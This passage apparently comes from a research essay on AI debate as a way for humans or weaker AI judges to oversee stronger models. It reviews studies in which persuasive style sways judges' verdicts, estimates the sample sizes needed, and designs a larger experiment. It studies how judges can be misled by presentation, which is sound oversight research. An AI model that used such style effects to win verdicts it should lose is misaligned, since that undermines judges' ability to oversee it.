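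*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* covers a case where parties must give something up to reveal verifiable information. Each party may then reveal less if it expects the decision maker to learn the information elsewhere, and the decision maker can end up worse off with more parties or better outside information. In a debate with strict word limits, quotations take up space, so a debater who knows that the judge has the story might similarly leave one out and use the words for rhetoric. No known debate experiment has tested this. A test would require telling the debaters how much their judge can see.

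Style affects whether the judge recognises the fact. A decisive sentence may have no effect if the judge loses it among a dozen others or can't understand the jargon around it. Milgrom and Roberts show how competition can replace the judge's knowledge and suspicion, but competition does not guarantee careful reading. Their result is a reason to expect that an informed opponent can partly replace access to the source when a short, checkable fact settles the question. The result offers less support for this when no such fact can settle the question, and it does not estimate the effect of presentation.

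### What the main studies cover

| Study | Source access | Time | Judges' expertise | Did researchers vary style? | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | None | Own pace, with a minimum | Mixed, self-rated | Yes, on one side at random | Style shifted verdicts by 8.6 points |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations | Judge chose when to stop | Trained debaters who didn't know the story | No | 84% accuracy in debate, 74% in consultancy |
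| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations | Three rounds | Selected readers who didn't know the story | No, except the length of both sides together | 88% accuracy in debate, 78% in consultancy |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Whole passage | 90 seconds | Lay, passed a reading test | No, but they measured length | Choice rose 1.2 points per ten extra words |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Whole passage | Up to 5 minutes | Lay, best pilot judges | No | Arguments didn't significantly change accuracy |
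| Wen and colleagues, no opponent | Whole passage | Up to 3 minutes | Experienced readers | Only together with content | Readers accepted about 24 points more wrong answers |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | No text to consult | Three rounds | Lay | No | Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% |
| Kenton and colleagues | Article hidden, or nothing hidden | One or three rounds | AI judges of four strengths | No | Debate helped more often when an article was hidden |
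| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Whole problem | With or without rebuttals | AI judges weaker than the debaters | No | Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge and the judge checked its claims |

Only Liu and colleagues randomly varied one side's style, and their judges had the least access to the source. Researchers controlled style less in studies that gave judges more access.

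Four levels of source access, short or ample time, and lay or expert judges give 16 possible situations. For human judges of debates, researchers have randomised style in only one of them, where largely lay judges read at their own pace without the source. The untested situations include all those with expert judges, a tight time limit or verified quotations. Judges with verified quotations come closest to the judges in most proposals for AI debate.

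We can't fill the gaps by comparing rows, because the studies also differ in their stories, time limits and debaters, any of which could change the effect of presentation as much as access does.

### Why existing samples are too small

Liu and colleagues could not have settled whether the information asymmetry itself makes presentation decisive with 369 people, even if they had given half their judges the story. The number of people they would have needed can be calculated from their published interval.

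1. The 95% interval for the presentation effect runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, a width of 11.3. Such an interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the standard error is 11.3 / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 2.9 points.
2. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample. For a group of n people, it is 2.9 × √(369/n).
3. The difference between the effects in two separate groups of n people has a standard error √2 times as large, or 2.9 × √(738/n).
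4. If access halves an effect of 8.6 points, the difference to detect is 4.3 points. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% level, it has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The standard error can therefore be at most 4.3 / 2.80 ≈ 1.54 points.
5. Setting 2.9 × √(738/n) equal to 1.54 gives n ≈ 2,600.

The experiment would need about 2,600 people in each group, or 5,200 in total. With only 369 people split between two groups, the difference would have a standard error of about 5.8 points. An experiment of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference only if access changed the effect by at least 16 points, nearly twice the effect itself.

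Testing whether judges give style less weight takes even more people if the source makes the answer obvious, because the test has to compare pushes in log-odds, which are hard to measure when nearly everyone gives the same verdict. Liu and colleagues' estimate of 0.366 has a standard error of 0.12. With the same number of judges at 90% accuracy, the standard error would be about 0.19, and detecting a halved push would take around 4,500 people per group. If judges with the source were right only 70% of the time, about 2,700 per group would be enough.

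The detective stories suit the test well because readers chose the culprit over the rival about 70% of the time. They also help separate the explanations. If access weakens the presentation effect only by leaving fewer near ties, raising accuracy from 50% to 70% should reduce the effect only from 9.0 to 7.6 points. A fall to 4.3 points would be much harder to explain that way.

### An experiment that varies everything at once

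Liu and colleagues have released their debates, so other researchers could give the same manipulated speeches to judges in different situations. They would need more than four stories, because a result from so few might depend on the details of a single story. The benchmark that supplied the stories has 191, and using 40 would be reasonable. Balanced versions with the manipulation on each side would be enough, so they could leave out plain debates.

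The software would randomly assign three things: which side has the manipulation, whether the judge can open the story, and whether the judge has four minutes or twelve. An ordinary reader needs about five minutes for the story and three for the debate. In twelve minutes, a judge could therefore read both and compare them, while in four, a judge could read the debate and quickly search the story. With 5,200 people, each of the eight combinations would have 650.

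The same 5,200 judges can serve for both comparisons. The researchers would estimate the effect of access by comparing the 2,600 judges with the story to the 2,600 without it, and the effect of time by dividing all 5,200 by time limit. They might also want to know whether extra time helps mainly when the judge has the story to check. Detecting a 4.3-point difference between the two access groups in how much extra time helps would take four times as many judges, or about 20,800.

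The researchers would need to test judges' expertise instead of using self-ratings like those in the original experiment. Before seeing a debate, judges could define some legal and forensic terms and find the flaws in a few short arguments. Few people in an ordinary online sample would score high, so the researchers should also recruit lawyers and investigators. Because the researchers can't assign expertise at random, they should measure judges' education and reading ability too.

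Judges should give a probability as well as a choice, and the researchers should have a way to tell whether judges skip the speeches. They could remove the best true reason from one side's case in a random half of the debates. If access to the source reduces the effect of that reason and the effect of jargon by the same proportion, judges are probably ignoring the arguments. If it reduces only the effect of jargon, they are discounting style. The original interface keeps each speech closed until the judge opens it, so it could also record which speeches judges read if the researchers stopped requiring them to open every one.

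The basic version with 5,200 people would cost roughly $29,000 before the recruitment site's fees. This assumes the rates that Liu and colleagues paid, and five extra paid minutes for everyone who has the story.
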